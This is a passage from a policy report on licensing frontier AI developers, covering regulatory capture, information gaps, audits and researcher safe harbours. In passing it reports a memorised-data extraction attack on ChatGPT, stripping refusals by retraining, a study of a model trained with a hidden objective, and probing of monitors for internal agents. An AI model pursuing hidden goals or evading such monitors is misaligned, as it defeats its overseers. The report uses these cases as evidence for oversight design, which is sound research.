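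Frontier AI fits this model well because developers know much more than officials do. Limits on gifts, and on officials taking jobs with the companies they oversee, reduce pressure on an agency but don't close this gap. For that, the agency needs its own experts and computers to test models. In 2026, Anthropic promised staff and computing power to the government's testers, which helps them learn but also makes them more dependent on a company they are supposed to judge.

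### What AI policy experts think about capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines how AI companies influence American policy. It is based on 17 interviews with experts, one of them a group interview, held in January and February 2024. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The table shows the channels of influence that the experts most often considered important.

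| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
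| Media capture | Influencing policy through news coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. But the former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors would face the same costs. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

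These results are informed opinion, and the counts do not measure how much each channel changes policy. Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through personal contacts and showed each one a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before the United States had any general AI regulation to enforce.

Companies' later behaviour mostly fits the experts' view. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) records that Google DeepMind opposed California's proposed safety law, SB 1047, in 2024, and that industry groups with ties to the company opposed New York's RAISE Act in 2025. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, a review posted on an online forum, gives its author's impression that AI companies oppose regulation more in private than in public. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and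 colleagues, 2026) maps the industry's methods of influencing regulation more broadly. These include political donations, jobs for former policymakers and retaliation against whistleblowers, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

Sam Altman's call for licences in 2023 is therefore unusual. But a company that fights the creation of an agency may still try to use it later. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to abolish the commission that regulated railways, because it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it shows only what Olney expected.

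### Government leverage over licensed developers

Licensing could also give officials too much power over the industry. Suppose a new model would earn Larkfield $500 million a month. Its executives think that criticising the president in public would add ten percentage points to the chance of a three-month delay in approval. They stay quiet because the expected cost of speaking out is $150 million. No official has refused anything or made a threat, so journalists and courts have little to investigate.

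In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a similar argument about technology law in general. No agency can pursue every violation, so officials must choose which to pursue and can use that choice to "protect allies, punish enemies". One example is the allegation that tax officials singled out conservative Tea Party groups under President Obama. Another is the Trump administration's investigations of Harvard, Yale and Columbia, which critics called politically motivated. Both are disputed, and Dickinson cites later evidence that the tax officials had scrutinised groups from both parties.

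A licence gives officials more leverage than ordinary enforcement does. An agency has to bring a case and prove it to fine Larkfield, but it may be able to hold up the company's licence just by not acting. The unexplained export controls on Anthropic in 2026 led to speculation that officials were singling the company out.

Officials could also use a licence to influence what models say. Howard observes that whoever controls a model that people get their information from can shape what they believe. He was writing about companies, but an official with power over three licensed companies could affect the answers that most users see. China's 2023 rules for public AI services already require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and developers of influential services must undergo a security assessment. In the United States, courts would probably strike down an open demand for particular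 political answers under the First Amendment. A company would find it harder to challenge a hint made during a licence review, because it would have to sue the agency that decides its next application.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) worries that a central AI regulator would become a "legal chokepoint" for groups whose work AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. They could, for example, press it to require a licensed professional to check a model's legal or medical answers. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. He is less worried about AI companies capturing the regulator, and notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

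This is a good argument against an agency with broad authority over AI. It applies less to an agency that may consider only catastrophic risks, because a lawyers' association would have little to ask of it. Interest groups can also lobby Congress and the fifty state legislatures, and Ball accepts that any regulation would face some of the same pressure.

### Private gatekeepers and public ones

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he opposes letting a few private companies decide who may work at the frontier and what they may research. He compares AI with the early internet, whose open protocols let people build new services without permission. He also argues that safety comes from many people finding and correcting mistakes. He proposes a research commons, in which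 scientists from many institutions would share computing power and access to the most advanced models.

Although Konwinski opposes restricted access, his complaint supports one reply to Howard. Private companies already control access, so rejecting licences would leave that control with them. Anthropic chose the first partners for Mythos, and a hospital it left out had no right to be told why or to appeal. A government agency can be subject to public records laws, parliamentary questions and court orders. Moss and Carpenter also count the press, and the duty to publish proposed rules and take public comments, as safeguards against capture.

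The safeguards on public agencies have to work in practice, however. The US government still withheld every record it found about its 2026 review framework. Companies are also accountable to customers, who can leave, and to courts, which can award damages. A public agency therefore has an advantage over a company only if a law requires it to explain its decisions and outsiders can enforce that law.

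Making an agency answerable to voters also conflicts with protecting companies from politicians. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of mining accidents in which political appointees measurably changed how a safety agency enforced its rules, apart from any influence the industry had. This is encouraging for people who want elected leaders to control regulators, but a president could use the same control against a critic. Fixed terms for board members would weaken the president's hold over them but make the board more like the undemocratic body that Howard fears.

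### The case for restricting some capabilities

Howard responds to the danger of misuse by arguing that most people are not bad and would use powerful models to create and protect. He is surely right about most people, but if 100 million people could use a model without safeguards and one in a million wanted to commit mass murder, that would still be 100 people. Wide access would give them power over everyone else, and no one could hold them to account until after they attacked.

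How much other users could do to counter misuse depends on the danger. In software, defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws, so giving more of them access may make everyone safer. Millions of well-meaning users could help much less against a new pathogen, because making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than asking a model a question. Konwinski's comparison with the internet is weak here because an open protocol can carry instructions for a weapon but cannot work them out for the user, as a model might.

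Howard would rather protect the equipment that an attacker needs. If a desktop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers. He admits this would be a big job, but a smaller one than restricting the world's computers. A temporary restriction on models can support this plan by delaying attackers while manufacturers secure the printers.

A restriction is easiest to defend when it covers a named capability that adds a lot to what people can already do, and when it expires unless officials justify it again. It should also allow independent research. Konwinski's commons could support such research if scientists worked with the models in secure facilities and did not publish the weights. Someone would still have to choose the scientists and guard the models, but that would not have to be a company with products to sell.

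### Evidence and prediction

There is good evidence that frontier AI became concentrated without licensing and that AI companies have mostly lobbied against binding rules. Some regulators in the past kept new competitors out for decades, but it is unclear from the historical record how often industry pressure was the reason. Wei and colleagues add expert opinion about how companies seek influence.

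The main claims about what an AI licence would do are predictions. Howard predicts that licensed companies would pull so far ahead that nobody could restrain them, and Ball predicts that interest groups would use a central regulator to slow AI down. Supporters of licensing predict that an agency would stay answerable to the public and that restricting access would prevent a catastrophe.

If Congress created a licensing agency, people would accuse it of capture long before anyone could prove the accusation. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* examined 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Interest groups that failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say that industry had captured the process, even when all the groups used the same definition of capture. A fairer test would be to check whether the agency took longer to review newcomers'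 models than similar ones from incumbents, or refused them more often, and to compare the government's critics with its friends in the same way. Researchers could do this only if the agency published its decisions and the applications that companies withdrew.

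## What government learns about AI developers through licensing

A licensing agency can judge a model only if it knows enough about the model and the company behind it. Developers currently have most of that knowledge. Licensing could give government some of it, because a company that wants a license has to answer officials' questions. But officials have sometimes approved products they did not fully understand, such as the Boeing 737 MAX.

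### What developers know and officials do not

The information gap has three parts: what a model can do, what the developer does with it internally, and what safety measures cost.

Outsiders can learn a lot about a model's abilities once they can buy or download it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The company Scale AI developed the questions with the US government's testing centre and tried them on about 30 frontier models. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private because training on them could inflate a model's score.

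Officials need a developer's own test results or direct access to its models to learn what its next model can do, or what its present one could do without safeguards. Outsiders cannot learn either of these by buying a model.

Developers' internal use of their models is much harder to see. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, discuss models that do sensitive work for their own developer, such as AI research, writing training data or testing other models. If such a model were faulty, it could distort safety research, put weaknesses into code or corrupt the training data of its successor. Officials would want to know how long these models work without a person directing them and what share of their changes to the training process a human expert reviews, but they can't learn either by testing a product on sale.

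Officials also need to know what safety measures cost to judge whether a rule is reasonable. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, says that reducing its safeguard failures to one in a hundred would cost $10 million. The figure includes engineers, computing, and sales lost because stricter safeguards also block harmless requests. Larkfield has a reason to exaggerate, and even an honest estimate would not tell officials what a better-run company would spend.

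| What officials want to know | Licence application | Inspection | Public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | The developer's own results | Officials can run their own tests before release | Abilities of released models only |
| How the developer uses it internally | A written description | Officials can compare the description with logs and interview staff | Almost nothing |
| What safety measures cost | The developer's estimate | Past spending, but not lost sales or waste | Almost nothing |

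### Drug approval

Without a licensing law, a developer with embarrassing test results can withhold them and still sell its model. Another kind of law could let officials demand the results, but they would have to know what to ask for, and the company could dispute the request for months while its product stayed on sale. A company that needs a licence gains nothing from delay, because it can't sell the model until officials have the data.

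Drug regulation is the best evidence that licensing informs governments. In the United States, a company has to submit its plans to the FDA before it tests a new drug on people, so the agency knows about a trial before anyone knows the result. When the company applies to sell the drug, it hands over data on individual patients as well as its own conclusions. The FDA's statisticians can then repeat the company's analysis or try a different one, and inspectors can check the data against records at the hospitals that ran the trial.

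In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Journals had published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. Most of the disappointing trials were never published, and several of those that were published appeared successful. The regulator therefore had a much more accurate picture of the results than a doctor who kept up with the journals. Turner could show this because the FDA publishes its reviewers' reports on the drugs it approves.

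Approval rules can also produce knowledge that nobody had before. Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to show that a drug is effective as well as safe, so they run trials they might otherwise skip. AI developers have similar gaps in their knowledge. Britain's AI Security Institute found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A licensing requirement could push developers to look for that proof, though they might not find it.

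An AI agency with access to Larkfield's model could repeat many of Larkfield's tests within days. This would be an advantage over the FDA, which cannot repeat a trial on thousands of patients.

Its disadvantage is that a developer can run a test without anyone outside knowing. Suppose there are ten reasonable ways to test for a dangerous ability that Larkfield's model really has, and each independently has a 50% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one test finds nothing is:

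1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%

Larkfield could almost always find a reassuring result to submit. Officials who saw all ten results would expect about five to show the danger. To copy the FDA's approach, an AI agency would require developers to register important tests before running them and to submit every result. Developers run tests constantly, so the agency would have to limit the requirement to tests that an application relies on.

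### The Boeing 737 MAX

American law also requires approval for new aircraft designs, yet the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX without properly understanding MCAS, a flight control system that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS responded to false readings from a single sensor. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

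The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing originally described MCAS to the FAA as a limited system for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal part of the tail about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

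Boeing had the information that the FAA lacked. According to a 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of employees in this role reported feeling undue pressure. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the only pilot charged.

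The FAA had the legal power to ask about all of this, but it no longer understood the system well enough to know what to ask. Aviation authorities in many other countries relied heavily on the FAA's work, so its approval also made them less likely to check for themselves. After the crashes, the European regulator insisted on making its own assessment before letting the aircraft return to service.

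Delegation can still be sensible. Boeing will always employ more aircraft engineers than the FAA, and flying became very safe while manufacturers did much of the checking. The FAA failed by losing track of a design that changed during approval. An AI agency could lose track even more easily because, as Ball points out, developers update their models almost every week.

### Secrecy, fear and expertise

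A licence can inform the government without informing anyone else. Applicants will want their files kept confidential, partly for good reasons, since a detailed account of Larkfield's safeguards would help people get around them. The files would also attract spies and criminals. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about models, even under the present voluntary scheme.

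But if only the agency sees the evidence, university researchers can't check the agency's conclusions, and customers may treat the licence as proof that a model is safe. The public would know even less than before if Larkfield stopped publishing its own safety reports once it had a licence to show instead. An agency could prevent this by making a public summary a condition of the licence.

The threat of refusal can also discourage developers from looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may avoid examining its own practices too closely if it must publish unfavourable findings. Larkfield would have more to fear from a finding that could lead to the loss of its licence. Leniency towards companies that promptly report their own faults would reduce that fear.

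Hiring and keeping experts is also difficult, because the people best able to evaluate an application can earn more working for developers. Every specialist who leaves the agency for Larkfield takes knowledge of how officials think, which adds to the risk of capture. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators will have limited expertise and information, at least at first. They argue that officials are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules.

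They therefore recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, while regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers comply. Officials can learn more this way than from a fixed list of requirements. If an application form lists twenty tests, Larkfield will submit twenty results and may say nothing about a danger that the form's writers did not foresee. If Larkfield instead has to justify its claim that the model is safe, it has to explain which dangers it considered and why its tests were enough. The drawback is that applicants can't be sure what will satisfy officials, so Schuett and colleagues would replace principles with more specific rules as knowledge improves.

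### Comparing one developer with another

Officials can sometimes judge a company's claims without seeing its accounts. In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed yardstick competition, in which a regulator judges each company's costs by comparing them with those of similar companies.

Suppose a second developer, Fenwick, has to meet the same safety standard as Larkfield. Larkfield says this would cost $10 million and asks for a weaker rule, but Fenwick has already met the standard for $4 million. The agency has good reason to doubt Larkfield's figure and can ask why its costs would be so much higher.

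Shleifer was thinking of local monopolies whose prices a regulator sets. If the regulator lets each company recover exactly what it spends, a company that saves $1 million also loses $1 million of income, so it has no reason to save. Shleifer would instead base each company's payment on what the others spend. With *n* companies, company *i* receives the average cost of the rest:

payment to *i* = (sum of the other companies' costs) / (n − 1)

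If a government reimbursed AI safety costs in this way, Larkfield would receive $4 million, Fenwick's figure. It would lose $6 million if it really spent $10 million, but would keep $1 million if it did the job for $3 million. Larkfield couldn't raise its own payment by exaggerating, because its figure affects only what Fenwick receives. Since the 1980s, the American health programme Medicare has paid hospitals in a similar way, with a set amount for each type of case based on average costs across hospitals rather than the individual hospital's own spending. An AI agency would probably not reimburse anyone, but it could use the same comparison to decide whether to grant an exemption.

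The method fails if Larkfield is the only company, because nobody else's costs are available. It also fails if the companies collude. If Larkfield and Fenwick both say that meeting the standard costs $10 million, the agency may decide it is too expensive and relax it, which saves both companies money. Two companies can keep such an agreement more easily than ten, since any one of the ten could reveal it.

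When developers' costs really differ, the agency can misjudge a request even if everyone is honest. Suppose safeguards cost more for each language a model serves. Fenwick covers two languages for $4 million, and a third developer covers four for $7 million, so each extra language appears to add $1.5 million. If Larkfield covers six languages, the agency should expect it to spend $10 million, which is what it claimed. With only Fenwick for comparison, the agency might have refused Larkfield's honest request.

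With the third developer, the agency can adjust for one difference between companies. To adjust for a second, such as how many customers work in biology, it would need a fourth developer. If licensing drove out one of the three leading companies, the agency would lose part of its ability to judge the other two. British law already recognises this kind of harm in the water industry. When large water companies in England or Wales want to merge, the competition authorities consider whether the merger would make it harder for the regulator to compare the remaining companies.

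Having few companies also helps officials. Ball observes that the law can follow frontier development fairly easily, without a huge increase in government capacity, because so few firms do it. An agency could visit each developer every month if there were three of them, but not if there were three hundred. Ball adds that developers who share safety research directly risk breaking antitrust law, so a government or private body would have to pass the information between them. An agency that collected cost figures from each company separately would also give the companies fewer chances to coordinate their answers.

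Officials can also compare models' capabilities outside the licensing system. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models and found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Officials can test open-weight models without a developer's cooperation, but these tests don't reveal what Larkfield spends on safety.

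### What extra inspections add

An agency that doubts an application can send inspectors, but more inspections may not reveal much more. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, in an experiment covering 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate at about half of them and had to assign the extra visits at random. These plants obeyed the pollution limits only slightly more often than the rest.

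The researchers' explanation, published in 2018, was that the regulator already had some idea of which plants were worst. When officials chose where to inspect, they might visit the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators, and officials mostly reserved severe penalties for those. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection officials chose themselves reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. They also found that the regulator's information was still poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

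A new AI agency would lack even this rough knowledge. It would have few companies to visit but need to choose among thousands of experiments, internal tools and teams at each. Inspectors who picked projects at random would probably see a lot of ordinary programming. Quarterly reports, employee complaints and the results of earlier visits could help them choose better.

Gujarat's inspectors could also put an instrument in a chimney and measure what came out. Inspectors of internal AI use would depend on logs, which may not exist unless a licence requires the developer to keep them. Skilled visitors can still learn a lot when a company gives them access. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of the independent evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

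### Staff, money and access

The United States and Britain each already have a government body that tests frontier models and could supply the expertise for a licensing agency. Neither body has the legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

The American body is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and describes it as "tiny". If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the budget would pay for 40 specialists, with nothing left for computers. The budget is also less than 5% of the low estimate given earlier for the computing cost of a single large training run.

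Money affects what testers can discover. The British institute has warned that cheaper tests can understate a model's abilities, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). For example, if a model succeeds at a difficult attack once in 50 attempts on average, testers who can afford ten attempts will miss the ability 82% of the time, compared with about 2% for testers who can afford 200.

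The American centre has other problems. A director hired in April lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead officials to change or play down the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

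Voluntary agreements give the centre access to models before release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave access before and after release, but did not cover every frontier company or provide for public reporting. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

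Britain's institute is better equipped. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's annual report in July said the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers (DSIT (2026)). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* says the institute attracts talented people even though it pays less than private companies do (Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026)).

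The institute's access was fragile. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House withdrew its request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. A British licensing law would strengthen the institute's position, since a developer that withheld a model could not sell it in Britain. But developers might then release their models there later or not at all, and officials would still see little of what happens inside laboratories in California.

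### When licensing narrows the gap

A licence would help government learn most about a model's capabilities if officials received access to the model itself and the results of every relevant test. They would also need to examine the safeguards closely, which is practical because companies have already allowed it. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers and used the weaknesses the testers found to strengthen their safeguards.

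A licence required only for release would come too late to cover internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on internal use at least every 90 days, and sooner if something important changes. State laws already require some such reports. Charnock and colleagues admit that the reports are hard to verify without access to the models and the systems around them, so a licence would have to require inspections.

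Officials need to compare several developers to learn what safety measures cost, so a licence that keeps companies out could widen this part of the gap. An agency could limit the damage by keeping its procedures fast and cheap enough for newcomers, and by considering the loss of a source of comparison before it refused a third or fourth company.

All of this depends on the agency having enough experts and computing power. With a budget like that of the present American centre, it would probably have to rely on the applicants' own tests, as the FAA relied on Boeing's employees. Congress could also give officials access to models and records without creating a licence, and fine companies that refused. The advantage of a licence is that a company that doesn't answer the agency's questions automatically has to wait for approval, but this is of little use if nobody at the agency can understand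 the answers.

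## Oversight by outside researchers, auditors and civil society

Universities, non-profit evaluators and audit firms employ experts that a licensing agency may lack, but the developer usually decides how much access these outsiders get to a model.

### What outsiders can check at each level of access

Anyone with an account can test a released model by typing requests and reading the answers, and researchers have found serious flaws this way. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that a simple repetitive instruction made ChatGPT print passages it had memorised in training, some containing people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages with about $200 worth of requests. They told OpenAI and gave it 90 days before publishing.

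If a model refuses to help with an attack in a public test, the tester can't tell whether it could have helped. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers can search for weaknesses more efficiently if they can examine a model's parameters and internal activity, and that if they can retrain the model, they can remove its refusals, as a thief who stole it probably would, and see what it can do.

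An outsider needs internal documents and interviews with staff to learn how the hypothetical developer Larkfield decided to release its model, because even complete technical access would not show this. The documents and interviews can show whether Larkfield reported all its test results or only the reassuring ones, and whether its engineers objected.

| Access | What an outsider can check at Larkfield | What stays hidden |
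|---|---|---|
| Public use | Whether safeguards on the released model fail | Unreleased models, and abilities behind the safeguards |
| Deeper technical access | What the model can do without safeguards | How Larkfield uses the model and makes decisions |
| Documents and staff | Internal tests, warnings, security and release decisions | Whatever nobody wrote down or is willing to say |

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model requests, and failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, and the training data may have helped more than the parameters did. But the result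 suggests that an auditor with only public access could miss a fault that a better-equipped one would find within days.

Deeper access increases the risk of leaks, because each additional person who can copy a model's parameters might leak them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting part of an audit team read the most sensitive records on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise records that the company cannot share directly.

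### Protection for people who report flaws

Researchers who test a model without the developer's permission can face contractual and legal risks. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, even though testing safeguards requires such attempts, and the company can close the account of anyone who tries. American computer crime law also prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. It is also unclear whether the policy covers research into flaws such as biased or dangerous answers, which are not security holes in the usual sense.

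Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI is far behind ordinary software in handling flaw reports from outsiders. Software companies have long invited outsiders to report security flaws, often for a reward. Longpre and colleagues want AI developers to run similar programmes for a wider range of flaws, with a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow agreed rules. These rules might forbid harming real users and require researchers to give the company time to fix a flaw before they publish.

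They also propose a standard report form, so that a developer can reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Many flaws affect several companies' models. If a university team finds a way past Larkfield's safeguards, the same method may work against its competitor Fenwick's, but Fenwick may never hear about it if the team reports only to Larkfield.

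One objection to safe harbours is that criminals could call themselves researchers. The rules partly deal with this, because anyone who keeps a flaw secret and exploits it loses protection. A harder problem is that a successful test can produce dangerous information. If a researcher gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, reporting the flaw does not erase the explanation. A developer could approve testers in advance for the most dangerous subjects and leave other research open to anyone. Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours, but only for people who follow established good practice, so that the protection does not leave a gap in liability.

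A safe harbour mainly protects work that people can already do with public access. It does not give them Larkfield's internal test results or oblige Larkfield to fix anything. If the safe harbour is voluntary, Larkfield also decides which kinds of research to protect and could leave out the most embarrassing subjects.

### Scoring what developers publish

Researchers and civil society groups can also examine what a company has published. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academics at Stanford and other universities, gives developers up to 100 points for disclosing specific facts about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The 13 companies in the 2025 edition scored an average of 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power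 they use, and how people use their models and what effects this has.

The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The large American developers mostly scored near the middle. The index's compilers suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but see little benefit in a high one.

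In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve developers had published describing how they would manage catastrophic risks. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

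| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. This is useful evidence against a developer's claim that a commitment is impractical, because a competitor has often already made it. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy methods from other industries. Even so, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

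The wording also makes the promises hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If Larkfield promises to act when a risk becomes "severe" but never defines the term, a critic who thinks the risk is severe cannot show that Larkfield broke its promise. Some companies also measure their risks against those of competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues also found that several commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear explanation.

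Scores like these depend on documents. The transparency index measures disclosure, so a company could earn points by accurately describing a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. A developer would score well with a polished framework that its engineers ignore, and badly if it had excellent practices but didn't publish them. Assessors need access inside the company to distinguish these cases.

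### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues call for frontier AI auditing, in which independent auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

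The auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal use of models, its security and how executives make safety decisions.

Customers need to know how thorough an audit was, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information, take less on trust and consider risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers, and that the most advanced reach level 2 soon.

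Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Suppose Larkfield gives its auditor a model to test. At a low level, the auditor may have to accept Larkfield's word that customers use the same model. At level 4, the auditor would need proof of this, and proof that Larkfield has no undisclosed model running elsewhere.

Audits also become outdated. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding remains valid, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as company culture, with automatic monitoring of those that change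 quickly. Licences become outdated too, but an auditor could update an opinion without stopping a product from being sold.

Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that could gain influence or business from it, such as the evaluators METR and Apollo Research. Not all of them endorse every claim. Their strongest argument, that companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and possible buyers, does not depend on who makes it. Financial auditing is a less reassuring precedent for the quality of the audits. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then created a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

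### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An auditor that depends on Larkfield for its income has a reason to be lenient. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from Larkfield and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a critical report creates a 50% chance that Larkfield will hire someone else, honesty costs the auditor an expected $5 million. Now suppose an independent body rechecks one report in five, and an auditor caught in a false report loses its accreditation, which is worth $20 million. The expected cost of lying is $4 million, so lying is still more profitable. Rechecking three reports in ten would raise that cost to $6 million and make honesty more profitable.

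The other solution is to have somebody else choose and pay the auditor. Larkfield then cannot punish the auditor for a critical report, and even occasional rechecking may be enough to keep the auditor honest.

Duflo and colleagues, who ran the inspection experiment in Gujarat, also tested both ideas together there. The state required many industrial plants to have a yearly pollution audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. The rest were randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of those plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

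Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles such as soot and dust, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests they had picked numbers that would pass.

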